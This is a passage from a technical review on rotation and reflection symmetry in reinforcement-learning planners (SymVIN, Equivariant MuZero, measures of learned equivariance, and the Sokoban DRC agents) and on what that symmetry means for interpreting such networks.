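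The choice of ρ rules out some explanations before anyone looks at the weights. If the designer makes a channel invariant, its values move with the squares when the board is rotated but don't otherwise change. That channel can't encode "the agent will push this box right", because after a quarter turn the same value would have to encode "down".

### The first equivariant agents

Early research on MDP homomorphisms tried to discover which state-action pairs in a task were equivalent. In their 2020 work on MDP homomorphic networks, van der Pol and colleagues instead assumed that the designer already knew the symmetry, and they built it into the policy network.

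They also automated the construction of layers, which researchers had worked out by hand for each new group. Their "symmetrizer" takes any weight matrix W and averages its transformed versions:

S(W) = (1/|G|) Σ_g K_g⁻¹ W L_g,

where |G| is the size of the group, L_g transforms the layer's input and K_g transforms its output. Take a layer with inputs "left" and "right" and outputs "push left" and "push right". If W has rows (3, 1) and (5, 7), swapping left and right in both the inputs and the outputs gives (7, 5) and (1, 3). The average has rows (5, 3) and (3, 5), which treats the two sides alike. The method symmetrizes many random matrices to find a set of building blocks, and training only adjusts how much of each to use.

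These networks learned faster than ordinary ones on pole balancing, a grid world and the video game Pong. But they had no explicit planner, and a planner adds parts that can break the symmetry.

### Value iteration on a map and its rotated copy

Value iteration is a standard planning algorithm. It starts with a guess for the value of every state and repeatedly applies the update

Vₙ₊₁(s) = maxₐ [r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s,a,s′) Vₙ(s′)],

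where the sum runs over the possible next states s′ and γ is the discount factor. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Symmetry into Differentiable Planning with Steerable Convolutions*, prove that on a grid this update is equivariant to shifts, rotations and reflections.

Suppose a three-by-three map has the goal at the top right and a wall at the top middle. Entering the goal earns 1 and ends the episode, other moves earn nothing, γ is 0.9 and all values start at 0. The first update gives the middle right square a value of 1, because it is the only square next to the goal that isn't a wall. The second update gives 0.9 to the centre and the bottom right, which are one step further away.

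If we turn the map a quarter turn clockwise, the goal moves to the bottom right and the wall to the middle right. We then start again from zero. Only the bottom middle square is one step from the goal, so it gets 1 in the first update. The centre and the bottom left get 0.9 in the second.

| Square on the original map | Value after one update | Value after two | Best move | Square on the rotated map | Best move there |
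|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| middle right | 1 | 1 | up | bottom middle | right |
| centre | 0 | 0.9 | right | centre | down |
| bottom right | 0 | 0.9 | up | bottom left | right |

The values and moves have both rotated with the map. This holds for any map because rotating all three together only reorders the terms in the sum and the options in the maximum. Every update therefore preserves the match between the original and rotated results.

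Value iteration networks, or VINs, imitate this algorithm with learned weights. A convolution replaces the sum, and a maximum over channels replaces the choice of action. A convolution uses the same weights at every square, so it can't treat a move into a wall as a special case. The construction instead treats walls as traps with an infinitely bad reward. Zhao and colleagues replaced the ordinary convolution with a steerable one for D4 and called the result SymVIN. They made the same change to ConvGPPN, a planner that uses a recurrent unit instead of the simple update, to produce SymGPPN.

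Each planner was trained on 10,000 random maps and tested on 2,000 others. The table shows the average success rates, in percent, over three runs. For the last column, the planner had to work out a 15×15 map from pictures taken inside a maze.

| Planner | 15×15 | 28×28 | 50×50 | From pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VIN | 66.97 | 67.57 | 57.92 | 50.83 |
| SymVIN | 98.99 | 98.14 | 86.20 | 95.50 |
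| ConvGPPN | 99.75 | 99.09 | 97.21 | 98.55 |
| SymGPPN | 99.98 | 99.86 | 99.49 | 99.78 |

Symmetry helped both designs, but ConvGPPN, which has no built-in rotations or reflections, did better than SymVIN in every column. The recurrent unit therefore mattered at least as much as the symmetry. On the largest maps, adding symmetry to ConvGPPN still reduced the failure rate from 2.79% to 0.51%.

The comparison kept the number of parameters equal by giving the symmetric planners more channels, so someone reverse-engineering SymVIN would have about as many independent weights to explain as with VIN.

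Someone interpreting the network would know in advance that every iteration is equivariant and reuses the same weights. But training rewarded only correct moves, so the "value" grids may not contain values. Zhao and colleagues also found that the planner worked better with a family of rotated and reflected channels for each square than with a single value. Value iteration needs only one number per square, so the trained network may be computing something else.

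### Equivariant MuZero

MuZero is an agent that learns a model of its environment and plans by tree search. One network encodes the board as a set of activations called the latent state. Other networks predict the next latent state, the reward, the value and the probability of each action. The search uses these networks to simulate many sequences of actions and explores the promising ones more.

Deac and colleagues built a version that is equivariant to the four rotations. Its latent state has four parts, all computed by the same encoder h:

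(h(s), h(R₉₀s), h(R₁₈₀s), h(R₂₇₀s)),

where R₉₀s is the board turned a quarter clockwise. Turning the board only moves the four parts one place along the list. To predict the next latent state, the simpler version of the model applies one network to each part separately, with the action rotated to match. Adding up the four predicted values gives a value that doesn't depend on orientation.

The simpler version is an ordinary model that runs on four rotated boards and combines its answers at the end. An interpreter needs to explain only one of the runs, but that run may be as complicated as ordinary MuZero. Unlike group convolution, this design doesn't force the channels inside h to be rotated copies of one another.

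Equivariant networks alone don't make the agent equivariant, because the search chooses the action. The search scores each imagined action by its average return so far plus a bonus, which is larger for actions that the policy network favours and the search has rarely tried. Deac and colleagues prove by induction that the search on a rotated board mirrors the original search:

1. At the start, all visit counts and average returns are zero on both boards.
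2. If the statistics match so far, an action and its rotated counterpart have equal scores. The search on the rotated board therefore picks the rotated action.
3. The learned model then predicts the rotated latent state, with the same reward and value. Both searches make the same update, and the statistics still match.

Step 2 needs a unique best action. Deac and colleagues propose breaking ties at random, so the two searches have matching probabilities but may make different choices.

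The experiments used two maze games, MiniPacman and Chaser. In MiniPacman, the agents trained on only five 14×14 mazes. Equivariant MuZero earned as much reward on rotated versions of these mazes as on the originals, while standard MuZero did much worse on the rotated ones. Replacing the equivariant policy network with an ordinary one made little difference, but replacing the encoder reduced performance to the level of standard MuZero. The gap between agents shrank when they trained on at least 20 times as many mazes. In Chaser, with 500 larger mazes, the partly equivariant versions still did best.

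### Planning with continuous actions

A robot that can move in any direction can't try every action, so its planner tests a random sample. If the sample contains the directions 10° and 80°, it probably doesn't contain 100° and 170°, which the planner would need if the scene were rotated by 90°. Zhao, Howell and colleagues (2024) point out in *Equivariant Action Sampling for Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that ordinary sampling respects the symmetry only on average. They restore exact equivariance by adding every transformed copy of each sampled action.

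How much the symmetry saves depends on the robot. In *Can Euclidean Symmetry be Leveraged in Reinforcement Learning and Planning?*, Zhao, Howell and colleagues (2023) extend the result about value iteration to rotations by any angle. They expect large savings for a particle that moves freely and smaller ones for an arm with two joints. Rotating the whole scene accounts for only one of the arm's joint angles, and the agent still has to learn the other in full.

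*Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (Wang, 2026) studies planners that predict future states in an equivariant latent space. Its main theorem shows that prediction error is the same in every orientation, including those absent from training, if the encoder, predictor and world are all equivariant and rotations preserve distances in the latent space. Under these conditions, rotating the scene rotates the predicted and true latent states together, so the distance between them stays the same. If the planner is also equivariant, the robot's whole path rotates with the scene.

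The theorem is more reliable than the comparisons, which come from a small single-author study run on a laptop. An ordinary model's error was 12.7 times as large in unfamiliar orientations as in familiar ones in two dimensions, and 17.2 times as large in three, but that model had never seen rotated data. Augmentation over the whole group reduced the ratio to between 1.06 and 1.46. Wang also stresses that a constant error is not necessarily small. In three dimensions the equivariant model's error was about 0.43, on a scale where predicting no change scores 1.

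### When the symmetry fails in places

Imposing a symmetry can do harm if the task breaks it. *Partially Equivariant Reinforcement Learning in Symmetry-Breaking Environments* (Chang, Park et al., 2025) uses a grid world in which the agent receives its own position and the goal's, but not the obstacles'. Suppose an obstacle blocks one move. The rotation-symmetric model closest to this world averages over the four rotations, so it gives that move and its three rotated counterparts each a one-in-four chance of being blocked, which is wrong for all four.

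Value updates then spread the mistake. Chang and colleagues prove that the error in the final state-action values is at most the largest single-update error divided by 1 − γ. With γ = 0.9, a local error could grow tenfold and affect states far from the obstacle.

As a remedy, Chang and colleagues train two predictors of what happens next, one equivariant and one unconstrained. Where the two disagree unusually strongly, a learned gate switches the agent from an equivariant network to an ordinary one. In the grid world, this agent matched a strictly equivariant one when there were no obstacles and outperformed it as the number of obstacles grew. Results on simulated robots were mixed. The gated agent was best at controlling a four-legged walker and a realistic arm, where strict equivariance made training unstable. But an ordinary agent finished with a slightly higher score on a hopping robot,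 and strictly equivariant agents finished with higher scores on a swimming one, whose task is almost perfectly symmetric.

The gate shows researchers where the symmetry assumption seems to fail. But they now have two networks to explain, and the ordinary one isn't guaranteed to respect the symmetry. Where possible, it would be simpler to restore the symmetry by including the obstacles in the state, like the goal's position in the two-by-two grid.

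### Why an equivariant policy can't pick a side

Imagine an agent facing a wall with equally short routes around it on the left and on the right, on a board that is its own mirror image. Write π(s) for the list of action probabilities in state s. The reflection g leaves this board unchanged, so equivariance requires

π(s) = ρ(g)π(s).

Because the reflection swaps left and right, they must have equal probability, like up and right in the two-by-two grid, so neither can exceed one half. A policy that always makes the same choice therefore can't go left or right. It has to choose a move that the reflection leaves unchanged, such as walking into the wall. A robot that outputs one steering angle has the same problem. The reflection changes the angle's sign, and only zero equals its own negative, so the robot has to steer straight ahead.

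The argument applies to activations too. If every layer is equivariant and the agent's memory is also symmetric, any trace of the left-hand plan has an equally strong mirror image. A researcher who finds both plans in such a state shouldn't conclude that the agent is comparing them, because the architecture makes it impossible to represent only one.

There are several remedies:

- The agent can draw its move at random from the policy. This costs nothing in expected reward, because mirror-image moves are equally good, and after one step to the left the board is no longer symmetric. It's riskier to draw every move of a long plan at once, which could combine half of one route with half of the other.
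- The designer can add random noise to the input, in a form that rotates and reflects with the board. The board and the noise together are almost never symmetric, so the network can commit to a whole plan.
- A fixed rule outside the network can settle ties, for example by preferring up, then right, then down, then left. This gives up equivariance only in the tied states.
- The designer can leave one layer unconstrained, at the price of losing the guarantee in other states as well.

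An ordinary network, such as the Sokoban agent's, can break ties anywhere in its weights, which makes its tie-breaking harder to find than a tie-breaking rule outside an equivariant network.

### Strides and borders

A network made of equivariant convolutions may still not be equivariant. Many networks shrink their grids by moving a filter several squares at a time, a distance called the stride. If the last placement doesn't reach the far edge, the filter misses strips along the right and bottom edges. After a rotation, it misses a different part of the picture.

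Edixhoven, Lengyel and van Gemert (2023), in *Using and Abusing Equivariance*, show that a layer avoids this when

(i − k) mod s = 0,

where i is the width of the grid, k the width of the filter and s the stride. On an eight-by-eight board, a filter three squares wide with a stride of two fails the test, because 8 − 3 = 5 is odd. A filter two squares wide passes.

A one-pixel difference in image width can determine whether a network is actually invariant to rotation. Edixhoven and colleagues trained a small, supposedly invariant network to tell an image from its rotated copy, which a truly invariant network couldn't do. It succeeded perfectly with an image 32 pixels wide and failed completely with one 33 pixels wide.

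Networks also come to use this loophole during ordinary training. In a rotation-equivariant classifier trained on ImageNet, the equivariance error of the last stage rose during training until it exceeded its starting value. The error in the last layers also grew on microscope images of tissue, which have no preferred orientation.

Zero padding around the edge of a board can give a network information about absolute position, which breaks the symmetry under shifts. But the rotations and reflections in D4 map the border of a square board onto itself, so the symmetry under them remains exact if all four sides have the same padding.

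An interpreter should test whether a network that its designers call equivariant really is. This is easy because the architecture specifies how the activations at each layer should transform. At every layer, the activations for a rotated board should equal the transformed activations for the original board, apart from rounding errors.

### Does built-in symmetry still pay at large scale?

With enough data and computing power, an ordinary network might learn the symmetry without having it built in. Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Does equivariance matter at scale?* by training networks to predict how rigid objects move and collide. They compared a standard transformer with one equivariant to all shifts, rotations and reflections in three dimensions, using training runs of 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations.

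The equivariant transformer's error was about half the standard transformer's at every compute budget, even when neither model saw any example twice. Brehmer and colleagues fitted the errors with the curves 1.03/C^0.268 for the standard model and 0.14/C^0.236 for the equivariant one, where C is the number of operations. On these curves, the advantage shrinks from a factor of about 2.3 at the smallest budget to 1.8 at the largest, and it would vanish near 10²⁷ operations. But the uncertainty ranges of the two exponents overlap, so the advantage may not be shrinking at all.

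When training data were scarce, augmentation made the standard transformer as accurate as the equivariant one, given thousands of passes over the data. The comparison also counts idealised operations, so two models with the same count could differ tenfold in actual training time, and standard transformers are easier to run efficiently. Brehmer and colleagues mention that prominent models for predicting the shapes of proteins and other molecules had recently dropped equivariant architectures in favour of augmentation.

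This is one physics task with no agent, and the largest run used about a millionth of the compute of the biggest language models of the time. The maze experiments with MuZero were smaller still, and the equivariant agent's advantage there shrank as the data grew. For interpretability, though, an equivariant agent only has to perform about as well as an ordinary one and be easier to explain.

### Taking an equivariant planner apart

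The experiments with SymVIN, Equivariant MuZero and the gated agents measure success, reward and speed of learning, but they don't show what the trained weights compute. The argument that built-in symmetry makes a planner easier to reverse-engineer is therefore based only on the architecture.

SymVIN would be a good place to start because we can test a definite hypothesis, that its grids hold values. If they do, raising the number at one square should make the agent move towards that square from nearby squares. The network may instead have found another way to choose good moves, perhaps using the extra channels.

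Built-in symmetry would weaken one test in such a study: repeating an intervention on all eight versions of a board. In an exactly equivariant network, if the intervention works on one version, its transformed copies must work on the other seven. Those seven tests can reveal a bug in the code, but not whether the explanation is right.

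## Do agents learn symmetries that nobody built in?

Most of the agents that researchers have tried to reverse-engineer have ordinary architectures, so an analyst has to measure whether training produced any symmetry. Researchers developed most of the ways to measure this on image classifiers. These measures test for different properties, so they can give different results on the same network.

### Comparing activations across an orbit

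The simplest approach is to run the network on every transformed version of an input and compare the activations. Kvinge, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant*, average the mismatch over a set of test inputs D and a group G:

E = (1/(|D||G|)) Σ_x Σ_g m(f(gx), g f(x)).

Here f(x) is the list of activations at some layer, and m measures distance. The test for invariance compares each f(gx) with the average over the orbit of x. If E is zero, the layer is exactly equivariant on those inputs.

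A network can have a low invariance error without having learned the symmetry. An untrained network gives nearly the same output for every image, so rotating an image hardly changes the output. When Kvinge and colleagues measured invariance using output probabilities, untrained networks were more invariant on unfamiliar images than classifiers with rotation symmetry built in. For internal activations, they therefore divided the error by the typical distance between the activations for different images. By this measure, the untrained networks were the least invariant.

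To use the formula, the researcher must also know how the transformation should act on the layer. Kvinge and colleagues mostly assumed that rotating an image rotates the grid of numbers in each channel without moving the channels. By this standard, ordinary networks trained on rotated images did not learn equivariant layers and became invariant only near the end. But a family of curve detectors would also fail this test, because rotating a curve moves the signal from one detector's channel to another's.

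*What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?* (Bruintjes, Motyka and van Gemert, 2023) allows for such families by comparing each channel with whichever channel in the layer best matches it after the transformation. It also replaces cosine similarity, the usual way to compare two lists of activations, with correlation, which subtracts each list's average first. For example, the lists (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0. Adding 10 to every number gives (11, 10) and (10, 11), whose cosine similarity is 0.995, although the two lists still have opposite patterns. The correlation is −1 in both cases. In one classifier, the cosine similarity scores largely followed the average activation from layer to layer, while the correlation scores barely did.

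### Fitting a linear map

A network may store a feature as a combination of neurons, and then no single channel has a matching partner. Researchers can instead look for a matrix M such that

f(gx) ≈ M f(x)

for many inputs x. If M is close to the identity matrix, the layer is nearly invariant. Lenc and Vedaldi introduced this approach for image networks in 2015, and Shahverdi and colleagues' equivariance error is based on it.

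In *SEIS*, Lin, Farrahi and Cai (2026) score equivariance and invariance separately, without specifying the transformation. They look for weighted combinations of positions in the original activations that rise and fall together with combinations in the transformed ones. Strong correlations give a high equivariance score. The invariance score is high only if the matching combinations also use the same weights. As a check, they rotated, shifted and rescaled one layer's activations directly, and the equivariance score stayed above 0.85 while the invariance score dropped sharply. But the method compares each channel with itself, so it too can miss a family of channels that swap places.

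A good linear fit does not prove that training produced anything. A layer that copied the board would fit perfectly, because rotating a board only reorders its squares. An analyst should therefore fit the same kind of map to the raw input and to an untrained network for comparison. The analyst should also test M on boards that weren't used to find it, because for a layer of 128 neurons, M has 16,384 entries, enough to match a small set of boards by chance. If M represents a quarter turn, applying it four times should restore the original activations.

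### The Lie derivative

For transformations that can be arbitrarily small, such as rotating a photograph by a fraction of a degree, researchers can measure how quickly a mismatch appears. Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, use

L f(x) = d/dt [ρ(g_t)⁻¹ f(g_t x)] at t = 0,

where g_t is a rotation by the angle t. The formula rotates the input slightly, undoes the expected change in the output, and asks how fast the result departs from f(x). For a point with coordinates (x, y), the function x² + y² has a Lie derivative of zero, because rotation doesn't change the distance from the centre. The function x has a Lie derivative of −y under an anticlockwise rotation, so it is not invariant. Averaging the squared size of the derivative over many images, and dividing by the number of outputs, gives the local equivariance error.

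The Lie derivative obeys the chain rule, so a network's error splits into contributions from its layers. Each contribution is the error the layer introduces, scaled by how much later layers amplify or reduce it. Gruver and colleagues traced much of the error to steps that shrink the grid and to nonlinearities such as ReLU. Both can cause aliasing, in which detail too fine for the grid turns into false coarse patterns. When the image moves, these patterns move by the wrong amount.

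The Lie derivative is of little use for Sokoban and other board games, because there is no valid board partway through a quarter turn and small rotations never add up to a reflection. An analyst studying D4 has to compare whole orbits or fit linear maps instead.

### What image classifiers learned

Olah and colleagues found families of rotated features by hand. Gruver and colleagues later measured equivariance automatically in 410 image classifiers. More accurate classifiers were more equivariant to small shifts, whatever their architecture. Some transformers were more equivariant than convolutional networks, even though convolution is meant to guarantee this symmetry. Larger models, more data and better training recipes all reduced equivariance error more than an architectural change designed to reduce it. But every type of network was less equivariant on unfamiliar kinds of images, so a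 symmetry measured on ordinary inputs may not hold on unusual ones.

Bruintjes and colleagues examined six large classifiers and found that the early and middle layers were more equivariant in the convolutional networks than in the transformer-style ones. Yet the models with the least rotation equivariance in those layers had the most in their final layer. This agrees with Bökman and Kahl's finding that a network's outputs can be fairly invariant even when its layers aren't equivariant.

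Bruintjes and colleagues also found that narrower networks learned more shift equivariance in their intermediate layers, which suggests that networks share structure when their capacity is limited. If the same is true of agents, larger agents may offer fewer templates. In another experiment, the early layers of a digit classifier had about as much rotation equivariance after training on upright digits as after training on rotated ones. Rotated features in early layers are therefore weak evidence that a network has learned the symmetry of its task.

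Lin and colleagues found that training on transformed images increased both equivariance and invariance. In the deepest layer of one classifier, the equivariance score rose from about 0.45 to 0.62 and the invariance score from about 0.28 to 0.41. In a similar network, the scores settled within the first 10 of 200 passes through the training data. These experiments used rotations of at most 15 degrees, combined with small shifts and changes in size, so they provide little evidence about the quarter turns and reflections of a board.

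### Symmetric on average

Training on transformed data can make an ensemble of networks equivariant, even though the individual networks generally aren't. An ensemble is a set of networks that start from different random weights, train separately and have their outputs averaged. In *Emergent Equivariance in Deep Ensembles*, Gerken and Kessel (2024) proved that if the networks are infinitely wide and the training data include every transformed copy of each example, the average output over all possible starting weights is exactly equivariant. This holds throughout training, even for inputs unlike the training data.

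The average of two networks can be invariant to swapping the inputs even if neither network is. Suppose one computes 3x₁ + x₂ and the other computes x₁ + 3x₂. Changing the input from (1, 0) to (0, 1) changes the first network's output from 3 to 1 and the second's from 1 to 3. Their average, 2x₁ + 2x₂, is 2 for both inputs.

*Ensembles provably learn equivariance through data augmentation* (2024) shows that the networks don't have to be infinitely wide. The proof has three steps:

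1. Every setting of the weights has transformed counterparts, which compute the transformed versions of the same function. Standard random initialization makes them all equally likely.
2. Because the training data are symmetric, counterparts that start out as transformed copies of each other have the same chance of remaining so. The distribution of weights therefore stays symmetric throughout training.
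3. Averaging over this distribution counts every network as often as its counterparts, so their biases cancel.

The architecture must be able to represent all the counterparts. Square filters can, but a filter shape with some corners missing can't if rotation would move weights into the missing corners. For each filter shape, the experiments used an ensemble of 1,000 networks trained on rotated handwritten digits. On photographs, the ensemble with a symmetric filter shape gave the same answer for an average of 3.89 of the four rotations, compared with 3.66 for the ensemble with an asymmetric shape.

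An ensemble can respect a symmetry much more closely than its individual members do. Gerken and Kessel trained networks to predict the energy of a five-by-five grid of magnetic spins, which doesn't change when the grid rotates. On unfamiliar grids, the predictions of large ensembles of wide networks varied by about 0.8% of a typical energy across the four rotations, compared with 82% for individual networks.

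An interpreter usually has one network, and the ensemble theorem reveals little about it. *Boosting Data Augmentation with Stochastic Weight Averaging* (2026) notes that a single set of initial weights is not a symmetric distribution unless the weights are already symmetric. *Equivariance and Augmentation for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) studies networks that learn a probability distribution over weights. It proves that if the parameters of this distribution start out symmetric, training on transformed data keeps them symmetric. Ordinary random weights are almost never symmetric at the start. However, *Data Augmentation and Regularization for Learning Group Equivariance* (2025) obtains equivariance in individual networks by training on transformed data and adding a regularization term to the training objective.

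Explaining an ensemble would not help either, since someone would have to explain every member. But the theorem suggests that retraining can help find the source of a bias. Suppose a Sokoban agent handles pushes to the right better than pushes to the left. If other training runs favour other directions equally often, the bias probably came from the starting weights. If every run favours the right, the task, the data or the architecture is probably asymmetric. However, the theorems cover networks that learn from a fixed source of examples. An agent's own moves determine what it sees, which could amplify a small early bias.

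### One maze, two learning algorithms

Halvagal and colleagues compared two maze-solving networks to find out which symmetries agents represent when nobody builds them in. The maze copied one that neuroscientists had built for mice, drawn as a grid and seen from above. Reaching the goal takes six choices, each between two passages. The agent moves up, down, left or right, and earns a reward of 1 at the goal and nothing elsewhere.

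The important symmetry here comes from the layout of the passages, not from D4. They branch like a tree, with the goal on one branch. A wrong turn leads into a region that splits repeatedly into similar dead ends. Squares in corresponding places in these dead ends are equivalent, because the way back is equally long and involves corresponding moves. An MDP homomorphism merges such squares, which Halvagal and colleagues call MDP-symmetric.

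One network was trained with DQN and another with PPO. DQN learns the value of every action in every state and picks the action with the highest value. PPO adjusts action probabilities directly and learns to estimate values only to make training steadier. Before the output layer, both networks had two convolutional layers followed by two layers of 128 neurons.

After the DQN and PPO networks had both learned to solve the maze consistently, Halvagal and colleagues recorded each network's activations for every state, subtracted the average activation, and computed the cosine similarity between every pair of states. They then compared the average similarity of MDP-symmetric pairs, pairs with the same best action, and all pairs. The DQN network grouped MDP-symmetric states together, while the PPO network grouped states by best action.

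This fits what each algorithm has to learn. Symmetric states have the same value, so grouping them can help a network predict values. Grouping states that call for the same action can help a network choose actions. PPO's value estimates were also less accurate than DQN's, which suggests that learning the policy was the main influence on the layers shared by PPO's policy and value outputs. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reaches a compatible conclusion by analyzing ideal representations. The best representation for predicting value separates states with different values, and in the paper's example it doesn't contain enough information to choose the best action.

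Halvagal and colleagues write that, in this maze, a good encoding of value produces the same pattern as the MDP symmetry. The DQN may therefore represent only the distance to the goal, and not which parts of the maze correspond to each other. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers would need states that have the same value but are not symmetric.

### Could something else explain the difference?

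Grouping states by MDP symmetry can be told apart from grouping them by best action because most pairs of states that share a best action aren't symmetric. Halvagal and colleagues found that 2.4% of all pairs are MDP-symmetric and 30% share a best action. Of the symmetric pairs, 62% also share a best action. These make up about 1.5% of all pairs, or only 5% of the pairs that share a best action. Some similarity between same-action states is therefore unavoidable in the DQN network, but MDP symmetry can't account for the grouping in the PPO network.

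The figures also show that the DQN network can't be fully invariant, because the two states in the other 38% of symmetric pairs need different moves. If their activations were identical in the last hidden layer, the network would give both states the same action values and choose the same move, which would be wrong for one of them. The network must therefore encode which of the two states the agent is in, but an average similarity doesn't show where in the network this is encoded.

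Another possible explanation is that DQN learns from a store of past moves, while PPO learns from the moves its current policy makes. Halvagal and colleagues therefore trained a third algorithm, Deep SARSA, which learns values like DQN but from current experience like PPO. They used a smaller maze with four levels, retrained DQN and PPO on it, and gave Deep SARSA extra rewards for approaching the goal. Deep SARSA's network grouped MDP-symmetric states, as DQN's did, and grouped states only weakly by action. This is good evidence that the learning objective matters more than the source of the experience, at least in this kind of maze.

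Early in training, the activations for all states became more alike. The similarity then persisted mainly among MDP-symmetric states in the DQN and among same-action states in the PPO network. Both patterns emerged before performance peaked, so an agent that still makes mistakes may already have the internal structure that researchers want to study.

### Other games

The results were weaker in games whose full symmetries are unknown. For these, Halvagal and colleagues tested mirror symmetry instead, left-right in the pole-balancing task Cartpole and top-bottom in the video game Pong. In Cartpole, the DQN and PPO networks both had similar activations for states with the same chosen action, but only DQN's activations were more similar for mirrored states than for random pairs. In Pong, DQN's activations were only slightly more similar for mirrored states than for random pairs. PPO's were again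 similar for states with the same chosen action, but only in the network's last layers.

They also tested whether representing the symmetry helps an agent learn a new game. Each agent trained on one Atari game for 10 million steps, received a new output layer, and then trained on another. The table gives the average reward over three runs near the end of training on the second game. In each cell, the number before the arrow is for an agent without the earlier training.

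| First game | Second game | DQN | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | Breakout | 4.15 → 4.90 | 5.13 → 4.73 |
| Space Invaders | Breakout | 4.15 → 5.45 | 5.13 → 5.06 |
| Breakout | Pong | 11.78 → 12.69 | 2.12 → −1.67 |
| Space Invaders | Pong | 11.78 → 5.89 | 2.12 → −2.05 |
| Breakout | Space Invaders | 19.27 → 19.29 | 15.72 → 15.17 |
| Pong | Space Invaders | 19.27 → 20.17 | 15.72 → 16.82 |

Earlier training raised DQN's score in five of the six cases, though one increase was negligible, and lowered PPO's score in five. Many of these changes are smaller than the variation between results, and the algorithms differ in other ways besides their representations. Halvagal and colleagues call the link a correlation.

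They point out that the mirror symmetry changes direction in DQN's one clear failure, from Space Invaders to Pong, but not in its largest gain. However, the direction also changes between Breakout and Pong, and DQN improved both from Breakout to Pong and from Pong to Breakout. The symmetry explanation therefore fits only some of the results in the table.

### A language model reading a maze

Halvagal and colleagues also gave a small version of the maze, with 15 junctions, to Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a large language model they hadn't trained on the task. The prompt described the maze, named a starting junction and asked the model to find its way to the goal. They numbered the junctions at random so that the numbers gave no clue to the layout, and recorded the model's activations just after it had processed its location.

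The same maze was described in six formats. One was an ASCII tree, a text diagram that uses indentation to show how the passages branch. Another was a shuffled list of connections, such as "9 north to 14". For all six formats, junctions with the same best action had similar activations.

MDP symmetry was harder to detect because junctions at the same depth in the tree may have similar activations whether or not they are equivalent. The test was therefore whether activations were more similar among MDP-symmetric junctions than among junctions at the same depth. This effect appeared with the ASCII tree, was weaker with a list in branching order, and did not appear with the shuffled list.

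The model's weights were the same every time, so the format of the prompt must have caused the difference. An interpreter who tested only the shuffled list would have concluded that the model doesn't represent this symmetry. But the experiment covered only one model and one small maze. The researchers also didn't intervene on the activations, so the model may not have used the symmetry to choose its moves.

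### What the similarity scores leave out

Cosine similarity between the activations for two states tests for invariance, so a perfectly equivariant representation can fail the test. Suppose a layer has four neurons that stand for up, right, down and left, and one state activates only "up", giving activations (1, 0, 0, 0). After a quarter turn the activations are (0, 1, 0, 0), and the cosine similarity is 0. If all four directions are equally common, subtracting the average activations first makes it −1/3. The PPO network could therefore represent the maze's symmetry equivariantly, with activations that change in a consistent way between symmetric states, and still get a low score.

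Halvagal and colleagues leave the test for equivariance to later work. They propose fitting a matrix W such that z(gs) ≈ W z(s), where z(s) is the list of activations for state s, and comparing how well W fits and how it is structured across algorithms. The existing results show that PPO's network isn't close to invariant under the MDP symmetry, but it could still be equivariant.

Researchers could also train the symmetry into an agent and see what changes. Halvagal and colleagues suggest adding an objective to PPO that rewards similar activations for symmetric states, to test whether this improves transfer. *Structuring Value Representations via Geometric Coherence in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) develops a related objective for networks that predict action values. The network learns candidate symmetries, each made up of a matrix that transforms its features and a relabelling of the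 actions. The objective penalizes the network when its values don't match under these symmetries. The learned matrices would give an interpreter specific symmetries to test.

For now, the training algorithm is a useful clue about where to start. In a DQN agent, an analyst might study the activations in one dead end and check whether the explanation also holds in the equivalent ones. For a PPO agent, looking for a feature that means "go right" wherever the agent is may be more productive. Such a feature also shortens the description of the network, but it doesn't justify treating symmetric parts of the maze as copies.

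Comparing states also assumes that each observation corresponds to one state. This fails for recurrent agents, which carry activations from one step to the next, so the same board can produce different activations depending on what came before. The Sokoban agent that Bush and colleagues studied is recurrent, so testing it for D4 symmetry would require replaying a whole episode with every board and move rotated, and comparing the activations step by step.

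## What does the best-understood planning network show?

The best-understood planning networks are two recurrent agents that play Sokoban, both built on the Deep Repeating ConvLSTM (DRC) architecture. Guez and colleagues introduced DRC in 2019 and found that it solved more levels when it had time to compute before its first move. This looked like planning but didn't show how the network did it. DRC's convolutional layers give it translation symmetry, with some exceptions. It has no built-in rotation or reflection symmetry, so any symmetry between up, down, left and right has to come mainly from training.

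### Nine layers of computation for each move

A ConvLSTM layer keeps a grid of numbers from one step to the next and updates it by convolution. DRC(3,3), the version that researchers analyzed, stacks three of these layers and runs the stack three times per move, so nine layers of computation precede every move. Each run is called a "tick". Each layer has 32 channels, or 96 in all, and each channel holds one number per board square. The kernels are three squares wide, so information mostly travels one square per layer.

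A layer computes its output h from a memory c:

c = f × c_old + i × j and h = o × tanh(c).

The terms i, j, f and o are "gates". Each gate adds up convolutions of the encoded picture, another layer's output and the layer's own previous output, then squashes the sum into a limited range. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* reports that replacing the old memory c with its average at the start of each move lowered performance by 21%, and doing the same to f lowered it by less than 3%. When any other gate was replaced with its average, the network solved no levels. A good approximation is therefore h ≈ o × tanh(μ + i × j), where μ is a constant, and an analyst can concentrate on the kernels that feed i, j and o.

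Bush and colleagues trained their network on 250 million moves. Its input is an eight-by-eight grid with seven kinds of square, and it solves 97.3% of unseen levels of ordinary difficulty. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues trained another network on 2 billion moves and released it publicly. Its input is a ten-by-ten picture whose outer ring is always wall, and it has 1.29 million parameters. *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, by Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, compares it with GPT-2 small, a language model about a hundred times larger.

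The released network solves 76.6% of medium-difficulty levels and 42.8% of hard ones. If it processes the starting board six extra times before moving, these figures rise to 81.3% and 49.7%. It also learned to gain computing time by walking in circles, which it often does at the start of a level. Taufeeque and colleagues found that forcing the six extra processing steps removed about 75% of these early circles.

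### Reading the plan one square at a time

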